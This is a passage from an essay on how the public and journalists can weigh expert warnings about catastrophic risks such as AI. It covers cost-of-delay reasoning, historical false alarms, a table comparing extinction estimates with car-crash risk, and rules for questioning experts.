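How much time people can spend on reasons depends on what a delay would cost. Suppose a warning has a one in ten chance of being true, and precautions that cost 20 units would prevent the disaster. Acting at once costs 20. Waiting for an investigation that settles the question costs nothing if the warning is false. If it is true, waiting costs 20 plus D, the damage done in the meantime. The average cost of waiting is then

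0.1 × (20 + D)

which is less than 20 as long as D is below 180. So it pays to investigate first unless the delay itself would do nine times as much damage as the precautions cost. For cheap precautions that is not much. The journalist and philosopher Vanessa Schipani makes a similar point about face masks, in an interview with Time. People who thought a mask was only a minor inconvenience could support a rule to wear one before the evidence was complete.

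Expensive or drastic precautions need more scrutiny, because false alarms happen. In 1995 Russian warning systems mistook a Norwegian weather rocket for a possible nuclear attack, as Meyer recounts. President Boris Yeltsin had the nuclear briefcase open before Russia's leaders decided the alarm was false. They had hardly any time, and acting on the warning would have caused the catastrophe. The Irish Times column describes a slower false alarm. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted famines that would kill hundreds of millions of people. Western governments pressed poorer countries to limit their populations, and India began a campaign of compulsory sterilisation. Birth rates then fell, harvests grew, and the famines never came.

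AI experts also disagree about how soon dangerous systems might arrive. Someone who expects them within a few years will think the public should act on the warning now, while someone who expects them much later, or never, will want to see the reasons first. Urgency therefore can't settle whether to trust the experts, because readers must already trust someone's forecast to know that the matter is urgent.

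### Giving people something to check

A model whose inputs readers can change makes it harder to mistake an assumption for a finding. The car-crash comparison is simple enough to show this, because only one of its inputs is seriously in doubt. An American has about a 0.83 per cent chance of dying in a crash over 78 years, the time between the forecasting tournament and 2100. The table compares this with several figures for extinction over the same period:

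| Source of the figure | Chance of extinction | Compared with a fatal crash |
|---|---|---|
| Stern's assumption | 7.5% | 9 times as likely |
| Tournament experts (median) | 6% | 7 times as likely |
| College graduates, asked for a percentage | 5% | 6 times as likely |
| Superforecasters (median) | 1% | About as likely |
| College graduates, asked for "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 125,000 times less likely |

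The headlines of 2016 may have been true. Extinction is the greater danger if the experts' median is right, and the two dangers are about equal if the superforecasters' median is right. A reader who sees the whole table can tell that the comparison depends on a judgement, and whose judgement it is, but readers could not learn this from the headlines.

A model can't help people decide how much a distant future matters, or which futures would be a loss. Cremer and Kemp think surveys should explore those questions but are not enough alone. In one study they cite, ordinary people's intuitions partly matched the field's arguments, but the result depended heavily on how the researchers framed the questions. They therefore also want people to deliberate together. A panel of randomly chosen citizens who heard witnesses from several sides would avoid two weaknesses of the Harvard talk, where people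 chose whether to attend and the only speaker came from one side.

Most people will never sit on a panel, so their understanding depends heavily on how journalists handle experts. Time cites a study of news in nine countries in which experts made up 26 per cent of sources online, 19 per cent in print and 10 per cent on television. The media scholar Matt Carlson argues that journalists use quotations as evidence. Once a reporter has said who made a claim, the burden of proving it passes to the source. This would help explain why Stern's figure was repeated so widely, since each writer could truthfully say that somebody respectable had published it.

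Time's paper, published by the Reuters Institute in Oxford, collects rules for doing better from philosophers, sociologists and other journalists. One of several rules about choosing experts is to give more weight to accuracy than to fame, because Philip Tetlock found that better-known experts tended to make worse forecasts. Newsrooms could ask experts for percentages instead of words like "likely" and record how their forecasts turn out. This would help with elections and inflation, but a good record on short-term questions has not so far shown whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

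Before reporting a consensus, journalists can apply three tests from the philosopher Boaz Miller. The experts should share standards of evidence, rely on several kinds of evidence, and come from varied backgrounds. Estimates of the chance of extinction by AI do badly on at least the second test, since nearly all rest on judgement. Time also reports a warning against trusting whoever wins the debate. Having an answer to every objection can be a bad sign, since flat-earthers are often very good at answering objections.

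Other rules concern what journalists should ask experts. Schipani wants journalists to find out why an expert prefers one explanation to its rivals, what evidence would change the expert's mind, and whether anyone is looking for that evidence. The philosopher Kevin Elliott wants them to bring out the value judgements behind scientific claims, so that readers can compare those values with their own. Researchers who studied Danish reporting at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic suggest asking anyone who makes a prediction, "How certain are you and how probable is it according to what evidence?"

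Time does not test whether these rules improve reporting, but the 2016 case suggests which would have helped. The Oxford report was written by researchers who had good credentials and had spent years on the subject, so they would have met most rules for choosing experts. Meyer interviewed one of them, Sebastian Farquhar, who said the events in the report would probably not happen in any given ten-year period. That is consistent with a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, and with almost any smaller one. If Meyer had asked what evidence the 0.1 per cent was based on, the answer would have been that Stern had assumed it.
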